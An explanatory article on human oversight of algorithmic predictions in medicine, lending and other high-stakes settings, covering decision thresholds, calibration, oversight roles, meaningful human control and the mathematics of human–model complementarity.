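# Human oversight of algorithmic predictions in high-stakes decisions

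## Predictions, decisions and the person in between

Human oversight of algorithmic predictions means that a person, the overseer, checks the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model and has the power to step in when one is wrong. Doctors use such models to estimate whether a tumour is malignant, lenders use them to predict who will repay, and judges consult risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper that draws on computer science, psychology and law, defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The overseer can usually reject the model's output, but how much this helps depends largely on whether the overseer can tell a wrong prediction from a right one.

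### From a probability to an action

A prediction is a statement about a fact that nobody knows yet, such as "this scan probably shows cancer." A decision is an action, such as recalling the patient. Two doctors can agree on the probability of cancer and still disagree about the recall, because the decision also requires a value judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be, which the probability doesn't include. Recalling a healthy woman is a false positive, or false alarm, and sending home a woman who has cancer is a false negative, or miss.

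Suppose a false positive costs 100 units and a false negative 500, as in a test scenario from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). If the probability of disease is p, acting has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p), because the action is wasted if the disease is absent. Waiting has an expected cost of 500 × p. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when p is greater than 100 / (100 + 500), or one in six. This cut-off, called the decision threshold, depends only on the ratio of the two costs, not on the scan, and computing it requires both costs.

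Thresholds used in practice can look surprisingly low. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, cite an American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs once a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%. Nearly all women just above that threshold will stay free of the disease for those five years, so the threshold makes sense only if a missed cancer is considered far worse than a drug taken needlessly.

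Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) work through a fuller case in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A common threshold is 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries, asked which threshold they would use, gave answers from 5% to 40%. In a study of 894 women, the model with a 10% threshold flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, missing 20, and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its accuracy was 79%, but accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. If a missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, the errors add up to 20 × 9 + 164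 = 344. Operating extensively on every woman would have given a total of 460, so using the model is better, though by less than one might have hoped.

All of this assumes that the model is calibrated. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines a model as calibrated when the outcome occurs in exactly the stated share of the people who receive each risk estimate. ADNEX did not meet this definition, because the women in the study had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities added up to. A surgeon who acted at a stated 10% was therefore in effect waiting for a higher risk. A model can rank patients well and still be miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the patients in the same order but steer all of them away from extensive surgery.

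A setting is high-stakes when mistakes are severe, hard to reverse, and harm someone other than the decision-maker. A surgeon who misjudges a tumour harms the patient, and an official who wrongly stops a benefit leaves the claimant without money. A threshold for acting on a prediction may be right for the population as a whole and still harm some individuals.

### Where the person stands

Institutions place the overseer in one of four positions, and many use more than one at a time. In the first, the model advises and a person makes every decision, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the software's output beside it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) calls this by far the most popular way of pairing people with models. Under an approval rule, the system prepares each decision, but nothing takes effect until a person approves it. Under monitoring, the system acts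 by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. Under deferral, the model decides the cases on which its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. Online platforms moderate content this way. Software catches what is plainly prohibited, and ambiguous posts go to a moderator who understands the cultural context.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that approval and monitoring differ in kind. The two can look alike on an organisation chart, but an approver has to agree before any decision is issued, while a monitor can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Work therefore stops when an approver is absent, whereas a process without its monitor continues and every error goes through. An approver who signs without reading gives up that protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each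 decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

Deferral changes which cases the person sees. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) contrasts it with advice, where a human makes every decision with the model's help. Under deferral, a person may never see a mistake that the model makes with high confidence. The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples on request and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

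### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and a model judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers, such as malignant or benign. The person alone is right on 80 and the model alone on 90.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The person and the model disagree on 22 cases, and because only two answers are available, exactly one of them is right each time. In the four cases at the bottom, both are wrong, so comparing their answers cannot reveal the mistake. The best possible joint score is therefore 96, which requires picking the right answer in all 22 disagreements.

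Following the model every time gives 90. From there, each justified override adds one and each unjustified override takes one away. The odds are against the overseer, because the model is right in 16 of the 22 disagreements. Settling them by coin toss would bring the expected score down to 85. (The example counts all errors as equal, which the ovarian case shows to be a simplification.)

Real data can look much like this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then with an answer and citations from CORA, a system built on a language model. Their counts imply that, of 736 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both right on 473, only the physician's on 48, only CORA's on 171 and neither on 44. The physicians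 scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with CORA. CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time, and picking the right answer whenever the physician or CORA had it would have scored 94%. But these were exam-style questions with no patient present, so the physicians had little chance to notice anything missing from the text.

Overriding the prediction improves the decision in these 48 cases, as in the six in the invented example. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example of such a case, from the psychologist Paul Meehl. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl accepted that people may be good at spotting such exceptions, but he insisted on counting how often they are right when they claim to have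 spotted one. If their record is worse than the table's, the table should be followed: "always the actuary will have the final word." An overseer who feels sure of ten such exceptions among the 22 disagreements must be right about more than five of them to do better than always following the prediction.

### Formulas and control rooms

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compared expert judgment with formulas as ways of combining facts about a person. The earliest comparison came from Illinois, where in 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured each of 3,000 offenders up for parole. Prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of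 Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula equalled or beat the expert in every one. In their larger collection of 136 studies, the formula did better in 64, the expert did better in 8, and the two were about level in 64. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, also found the tools more accurate across 31 studies of violent, sexual and other offending, covering 45,673 judgments. Recht calls the contest rigged because, once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best prediction for people with identical records depends only on how often such people had the outcome, which is what a statistical rule estimates. The mathematics seems right, but the argument assumes that both sides work from the same record. In most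 of Grove and Meehl's studies the experts had extra information, but they seldom gained an advantage from it.

The subject's other origin is the automation of process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who automate a job because they think the operator unreliable still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. Often they add the task of monitoring the machine, which people do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since they can copy out readings without taking them in. The skills they would need to take over also fade with disuse. Bainbridge's more serious irony concerns competence. The plant has a computer because it does the job better than the operator,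 yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task", since an operator whose judgment was inadequate to begin with has no clear standard for rejecting the computer's choice. The attention problem belongs mostly to monitoring, since a doctor who reads every scan is not watching a display where little happens, but the competence problem can arise in all four arrangements.

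### When the prediction is an argument

Burgess's method produced a number, as do most risk scores. Meehl confined his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and to data that a machine could read. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Language models can work outside both limits, since they read free-text health records and answer open questions with a written diagnosis, with reasons and sometimes citations.

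Algorithmic predictions are often more accurate than the people who review them. In a study that Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science*, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model had only the electronic records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time. In EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that clinical decisions also draw on images and bedside examination. In the randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians working with a language model did not reliably outscore the model alone.

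A written argument gives the overseer more to work with than a bare score. Bainbridge asked for something similar when she wrote that, if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a pace, that the operators can follow. But the prose that accompanies a language model's answer may be a poor guide to whether the answer is sound. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged that only 61% of the sources CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some of those who gave way may have been leaning towards CORA's answer before they looked at its sources.

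## What counts as oversight

The physicians who worked with CORA could reject any of its answers, but some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Oversight therefore requires more than the authority to reject an answer, and several groups of researchers have tried to define what else it requires.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which twenty researchers wrote after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, says oversight must be deliberate, which means an organisation has to assign the job to someone and train that person for it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result helps, but she isn't overseeing the model. Often several people share the work. They monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a professional norm, and intervene when the comparison reveals a risk. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

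One of the paper's examples is software that flags possible bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist's task is to read the scan with the software's flags beside it. A senior radiologist provides oversight by auditing the diagnoses, and a safety officer does so by monitoring whether the software is getting worse over time. The distinction is between roles, so one person can hold both. The radiologist who reads the scan also oversees the software whenever she corrects one of its flags or reports that it keeps making the same mistake.

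Monitoring can fail because signs of trouble never reach the overseer, or because she misses or misreads them. Even when monitoring works, intervention can fail because she lacks the authority, skill or will to act, or because no available action would deal with the risk in time. A hospital could fill every oversight role and still not have effective oversight if its patients fare no better than they would have without the overseers.

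### Four conditions on the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what conditions a person must meet to reduce risk. They start from the premise that someone can reliably avert a danger only if some action would avert it, she can carry it out, she knows when and how to do so, and she wants to.

Sterz and colleagues define causal power as the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The amount an overseer needs varies. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing admissions software may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

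Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Lack of sleep undermines self-control, and so can the job itself, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A very fast reaction can still be self-controlled, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she aims to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overwrites high rankings of applicants of colour lacks such intentions, though he may have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs.

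On most accounts, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for something. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So an organisation can't fairly blame an overseer who had no way of knowing or no way of acting. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with a meaningful choice.

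Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as "sufficient" if it is enough for her to achieve her objectives. They leave the standard open on purpose, because contexts differ and effectiveness comes in degrees. As a result, nobody can establish that an overseer has epistemic access without first finding out whether she catches errors. This makes the four conditions much more useful for identifying what went wrong than for certifying an oversight arrangement in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on the same conditions, but this is weak corroboration because Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers.

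### What the overseer has to understand

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models understandable to people, call one demanding kind of epistemic access "intellectual oversight". It rests on the overseer's own understanding of the reasons for and against a prediction, as well as on authority to approve or reject it. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, used the term in 2023 to describe what was lost with machine learning. The makers of older, rule-based systems could inspect them and see exactly how they worked. Anyone with access to a machine-learned model can also inspect every number in it, but can learn little from the numbers alone.

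Héder points out that understanding always depends on what a person already knows. An explanation that satisfies an accident investigator may be useless to a loan applicant. Some explanations cover a whole model, for instance by using a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way, and others cover a single output. Whether either kind helps people catch errors is a separate empirical question.

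"Understanding" could mean understanding the model, the case at hand, or only the model's record of errors. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) retells an example that helps to separate these. A classifier seemed to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies without fail, but it relied on the snow, which appeared in most of its training photos of wolves and in none of those of huskies. It would label a husky in snow a wolf. Someone who knows dogs can see this mistake at a glance, without knowing anything about the classifier. Someone who knows that the classifier relies on snow, but can't tell a husky from a wolf, learns only that this answer is unreliable. Someone who knows only that the classifier is right, say, 95% of the time has no reason to doubt this answer more than any other.

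To catch a single error, then, an overseer most needs to know the case, and knowing the model mainly helps her decide where to look. But she should at least know the model's inputs. To overrule the actuarial table's prediction that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema, she has to know about the broken leg and that the table doesn't already account for it. If it did, overriding the prediction would count the leg twice. Sterz and colleagues similarly criticize the EU's AI Act because its list of what overseers should be able to do includes interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input.

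A record of errors can show that a whole class of predictions is inaccurate, even though it can't identify which individual prediction is wrong. ADNEX underestimated how many women had malignant tumours, and a statistician could discover this without being able to read a scan. The record also shows how much weight the overseer's own doubts deserve, and Meehl wanted people to count how often such doubts proved right.

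The overseer's understanding of the case must also be partly independent of the system. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive-care doctor who has long worked with early-warning software. She can override its priorities, but it has shaped her sense of what a patient in danger looks like, so a patient it misses may look fine to her as well. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise treats partly independent judgment as a precondition for assessing a system. In the 100-case example from the previous section, the person was right and the model wrong in six cases. If she came to share the model's mistake in three of those six, the best possible joint score would fall from 96 to 93, and she and the model would no longer disagree on those three cases.

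None of this helps if the overseer judges cases much worse than the model does, which Bainbridge worried was true of plant operators. In that case, asking her to form her own view of every prediction may make decisions worse, and tracking the record may be the most useful thing she can do.

### Four people in difficulty

A benefits clerk who may reject any of a model's recommendations but sees only a score has causal power and hardly any epistemic access. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes predictions and uncertainty estimates as "minimal tools" for an overseer. If the model is calibrated and always gives the more likely of two answers, even its least confident answers are right at least half the time. With only the score, the clerk therefore can't expect to raise accuracy by reversing any of them. If the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, reversing ten at random would on average correct one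 error and create nine, leaving 82 right. Unless she can open the file or talk to the claimant, the best she can do is pass doubtful cases to somebody who can.

An analyst who spots an error but cannot stop the process lacks causal power, so on her own she is only an observer. She may, however, be able to call a manager who can stop it. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for one person at a time, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* allows several people to share the work. The shared definition seems to fit this case better, since the analyst and the manager can avert the harm together if the call gets through in time. But sharing the work can also leave gaps in responsibility. When *Keeping an Eye on AI* recorded who did what in a hiring example, it found that there could be tasks for which neither of two official overseers was responsible.

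A doctor with three seconds per image may have the training to recognise every error but no time to use it. Three seconds can be enough to take in the evidence, as the worker at the stop button shows, but they are hardly enough for a faint shadow on a mammogram. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch among others, describes officers who approved the outputs of military targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. More time could help, but assembling a full picture is slow, and *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that this is precisely why organisations deploy such systems.

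A reviewer who is penalized for overriding predictions is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are merely unattractive, and her option to override is real, but the penalty weakens her intention to oversee well. If she must file a report after each override but not after an acceptance, she may accept a prediction she doubts when she can't put her doubts into words. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance have the same effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work can encourage fitting intentions, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Here the employer created the conflict, so a better interface won't remove it. If the penalty is severe enough, such as dismissal, it is hard to argue that she has causal power at all.

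### Approval, accountability and appeal

Approval is easy to confuse with oversight because the same person often does both. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to consciously monitor a process and intervene in it, so as to substantially reduce risks. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything therefore doesn't qualify. They also define oversight as separate from making the decision. On their account, a judge who weighs a risk score before granting parole is acting inside the process, and she oversees it only insofar as she also monitors whether the score is fit for use.

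That distinction is hard to draw within one person's thinking during a single hearing. But there is a sound reason for it, because someone who has to keep a process running has a motive not to find fault with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human-resources manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people whose applications look weaker, she can't fully do both jobs.

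Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition of accountability as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. Accountability can make an overseer more attentive, but an organisation can also hold someone accountable for harm they had no means of preventing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseers may then become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

A right to contest a decision leaves it to the person affected to start the review. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of the Dagstuhl seminar, includes a list by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that separates examination after a complaint from approval, monitoring and intervention. Complaints reveal only errors that somebody notices and objects to. A claimant will notice when a benefit stops, but a patient whom a hospital wrongly sends home may find out too late,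 and few people contest a mistake in their favour.

Some authors use the word "oversight" more broadly. The Dagstuhl report also describes "everyday oversight", in which users uncover algorithmic harms through their own experiments. This work is valuable because formal audits often miss such harms, but nobody has assigned it and it falls outside the stricter definition. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines oversight as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene, including the competence to restrain people's own problematic demands on technology. This definition is so broad that it covers much of what it means to use technology wisely, which makes it hard to test whether a particular arrangement provides oversight.

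### Meaningful human control

The idea closest to oversight is meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed it into a theory with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons bear. A weapon that tracks a commander's reasons would change its behaviour if there were children at the target. Good past results don't show that a system meets this condition, since the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background also had good results. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

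Tracing requires the same person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case, although each kind of understanding is present somewhere in the organisation.

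The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should track, which matters in ordinary medicine too. Suppose ADNEX gave no probabilities and only recommended the more extensive operation whenever the risk passed 10%. It would track the reasons of surgeons who share that threshold, but a surgeon whose threshold is 40% would keep getting recommendations she considers unjustified. A tool that reports the probability and leaves the threshold to the surgeon and the patient avoids this problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For instance, a fraud model might do exactly what a benefits manager asked and still defeat the purpose of the benefit.

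A system can be under human control in this sense without anyone watching it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, in this theory, control depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour follows people's reasons, and less on whether they operate it. Engineers could therefore bring a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists under control by giving it a separate lane. Control also doesn't guarantee that anyone is safer. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because it does what he wants and he understands what it does.

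Oversight is also possible without control. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a system that runs by itself and allows intervention only in extreme cases fails the tracking condition. Its overseer may still be alert, well trained and able to prevent the worst outcomes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the phrase "meaningful human control" as still relatively vague and contested in law.

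### Grades and layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so she has to know what is happening at that moment. In error detection, she identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that she and the model together do better than either would alone. This result is also called complementarity.

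Synergy accounts for the harm an overseer can do. If an overseer in the 100-case example corrects all six errors she can recognise but also reverses eight correct predictions, she lowers the score from 90 to 88 despite being excellent at detecting errors.

The same framework sorts oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people deal with single outputs while there is still time to act, as when a radiologist corrects the software's report on a patient. In the systemic layer, people look at many outputs together and may retrain the model or redesign the task. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order a retraining based on patients' reports. A surgeon looking at one patient could hardly notice ADNEX's underestimates, though they would be plain to anyone who added up all 894 cases. Professor Glotz's broken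 leg, however, would never show up in the totals.

Baum and Laux point out that a periodic review can change only future decisions, so it can't prevent harm that a wrong prediction has already caused. They still recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level wherever the person on the front line both makes the decisions and oversees the model. Someone who doesn't have to keep the process running can more easily assess it critically.

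### Two tests of success

The claim that effective oversight reduces harm requires comparing assisted decisions with either those of the model alone or those of the unaided person. In the 100-case example, where the model alone scores 90 and the person alone 80, whether assisted decisions beat either score depends on how the overseer settles the 22 disagreements.

| How she settles the disagreements | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides | Score | Beats the model alone? | At least matches the unaided person? |
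|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 0 | 0 | 90 | No | Yes |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 3 | 8 | 85 | No | Yes |
| Overrides ten times, with some skill | 4 | 6 | 88 | No | Yes |
| Overrides seven times, with more skill | 5 | 2 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Always keeps her own answer | 6 | 16 | 80 | No | Yes |

She needs more justified overrides than unjustified ones to beat the model, and at least as many good changes of mind as bad ones to avoid falling below her own unaided score. The second requirement is very easy to meet when the model is the better judge, because 16 of the 22 possible changes of mind are improvements. Even the coin-tosser meets it, although she uses no judgment to settle disagreements. Similarly, the physicians who used CORA did better than they did alone, but worse than CORA by itself.

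The right comparison depends on the realistic alternative. A clinic whose doctors now work alone can reasonably ask whether they would do better with a model it is thinking of buying. An agency that already runs a model and is deciding whether to pay for reviewers needs to know whether the reviewers improve on the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effectiveness by the reduction in harm from the system's operation, so the comparison with the model alone is the better test of oversight. The comparison with the unaided person shows whether the model helps the person, and an organisation that publishes only this figure can make a reviewer who does nothing look effective. Even where the law forbids the model to decide alone, comparing reviewed decisions with the model's own output shows what the reviewer adds.

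Counting correct answers can also mislead, because the definition concerns harm. Suppose an overseer's overrides catch two cancers that the model missed but add eight false alarms, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 84. If a missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, as it does at ADNEX's 10% threshold, she has prevented harm equal to 18 false alarms and caused eight. Her overrides therefore reduce total harm even though they lower accuracy.

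## When a person and a model can beat either alone

A person and a model achieve complementarity when they do better together than either would alone. For this to happen, the person must have something to contribute that the model lacks, and she must recognise when it matters.

Agreement between a doctor and a model can be much stronger evidence of a rare disease than either's judgment alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the doctor flags 70 of them along with 999 healthy people. A patient she flags therefore has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, and the same is true of a patient the model flags. If their errors are independent, both flag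 the same 49 ill patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill. A hospital that treats only patients who are more likely than not to be ill would therefore treat a patient after two flags but not after one.

This depends entirely on the two flags being independent. Suppose the doctor and the model both go by the same blood test and always flag the same patients. The chance that a patient flagged by both has the disease is then still 6.5%, the same as with one flag, but a doctor who thinks the model has independently confirmed her suspicion will put it at 83.1%. This mistake, called correlation neglect, consists of treating overlapping evidence as independent and so counting the shared part twice.

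### What assistance adds and what misuse costs

Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of assistance equals the marginal value of the model's information minus a penalty for misusing it. The marginal value is how much the person's decisions would improve if she used the prediction perfectly. The penalty is how far her actual decisions with the model fall short of that standard. The theorem holds for squared error and some related measures of loss. If assistance helps less than expected, a hospital can use this result to ask whether the predictions gave doctors no new information or whether doctors misused them.

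To calculate both parts, Amin and colleagues suppose that the person and the model are estimating a number, such as the severity of an illness, and that the loss is the average squared error. Each has some of a large pool of small, independent clues. The precision of a source, written τ, is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the precisions of independent sources add up. Three precisions matter:

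- τ_0 is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, such as the average severity among all patients.
- τ_H is the precision of the person's clues.
- τ_A is the precision of the model's clues.

The information overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The person alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) and the model alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). A person who sees the model's estimate and ignores the overlap has a loss of

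1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 1/T is what her loss would be if the sources were independent. The other term is the extra loss from overlap, which occurs because the model adds less new information than she thinks and she counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.6. We can picture the person as having 50 clues, each with a precision of 0.02. The table gives the losses for three models of increasing strength.

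| τ_A | Model's clues (shared with the person) | Person alone | Model alone | Pair, ignoring overlap | Pair, perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 (6) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 50 (30) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 75 (45) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The model with ten clues makes the person's predictions slightly worse. Four of its clues are new to her and would lower her loss by 0.0085 if she used them perfectly, but she double-counts the other six, which raises her loss by 0.0126. With 50 clues, the model predicts as well as she does and has 20 clues she lacks, so the two together do better than either alone. With 75 clues, the model has all but five of hers. She still does better with it than without it, but she would do better still by copying its answer.

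The lower threshold comes from setting the assisted loss below the person's own, which simplifies to T > 2λ(τ_0 + τ_H). If λ is below one half, any model with any information meets this condition. In the example, T must exceed 2.4, so assistance helps once τ_A passes 0.4. The model alone does better than the pair once τ_A passes about 1.21, so complementarity occurs only between these two values. More overlap raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one, until they meet at λ = 0.75. Above that value of λ, the pair never beats both the person and the model, and whichever of the two has the higher precision should decide alone.

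Perfect use means giving the model's estimate the weight that its new information warrants. This adds (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H) to the person's precision, or 0.25 when τ_A is 1. The person and the 50-clue model have 70 different clues between them, and someone who could see them all would have a loss of 0.417. Even with perfect use, the person can't get below 0.444, because she sees only the model's estimate, which mixes clues she already has with new ones. This is one theoretical reason to want a model's evidence as well as its estimate.

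### Do people really double-count?

The formula describes someone who ignores overlap completely. Much the same team, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), tested a version for yes-or-no answers in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* and found that the people in their data mostly made a different mistake. The data came from ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

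Estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. But the workers gave the models' information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers using Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference too small to show which did better.

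A person who trusts a model too little can do worse with it than the model would do alone, even if the model has none of her clues. By Kong and colleagues' formula, this happens to someone who gives a model 0.285 of the proper weight, as these workers did, once the model's capability (their equivalent of precision) is about 2.3 times her own. When overlap is high, though, distrust offers some protection. If someone ignores overlap and gives a weak model full weight, it can make her less accurate once overlap passes 0.5. If she gives it half weight, that can't happen until overlap passes 0.75. So a campaign to make people trust models more might help the ChatBench workers with GPT-4o and harm a radiologist whose weak software reads the same scan she does.

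Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose the worker's answer or the model's, whichever was more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy to 87.7%, just short of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the actual workers. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on each question, whereas the workers could read Llama's reasoning and presumably noticed when it was bad.

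### Being good at different things

In Amin and colleagues' model, the pair gains by combining two estimates of the same case. A pair can also gain if each party is better at a different kind of case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) imagine doctors and an algorithm grading a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors' average error, or loss, is 0.75 grades, and the algorithm's is 0.5. Patients come in two equally common types, A and B. A weight describes how close the pair's loss is to the doctors' rather than the algorithm's.

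| | Doctor's loss (A, B) | Algorithm's loss (A, B) | Weight on doctor (A, B) | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Sensible reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Sensible reliance, bigger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average and the algorithm's average stay the same from row to row, but the joint result ranges from worse than both to better than both. Donahue and colleagues derive the exact condition for the pair to beat both. The doctor is worse on average by 0.25, so giving her an average weight of one half makes the joint result worse by 0.125. Giving her more weight for the patients she is relatively good at improves the result by the covariance between her weight and the algorithm's relative weakness. The pair beats both when this improvement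 is more than 0.125. With sensible reliance it is 0.100, which isn't enough, but with bigger differences it is 0.175.

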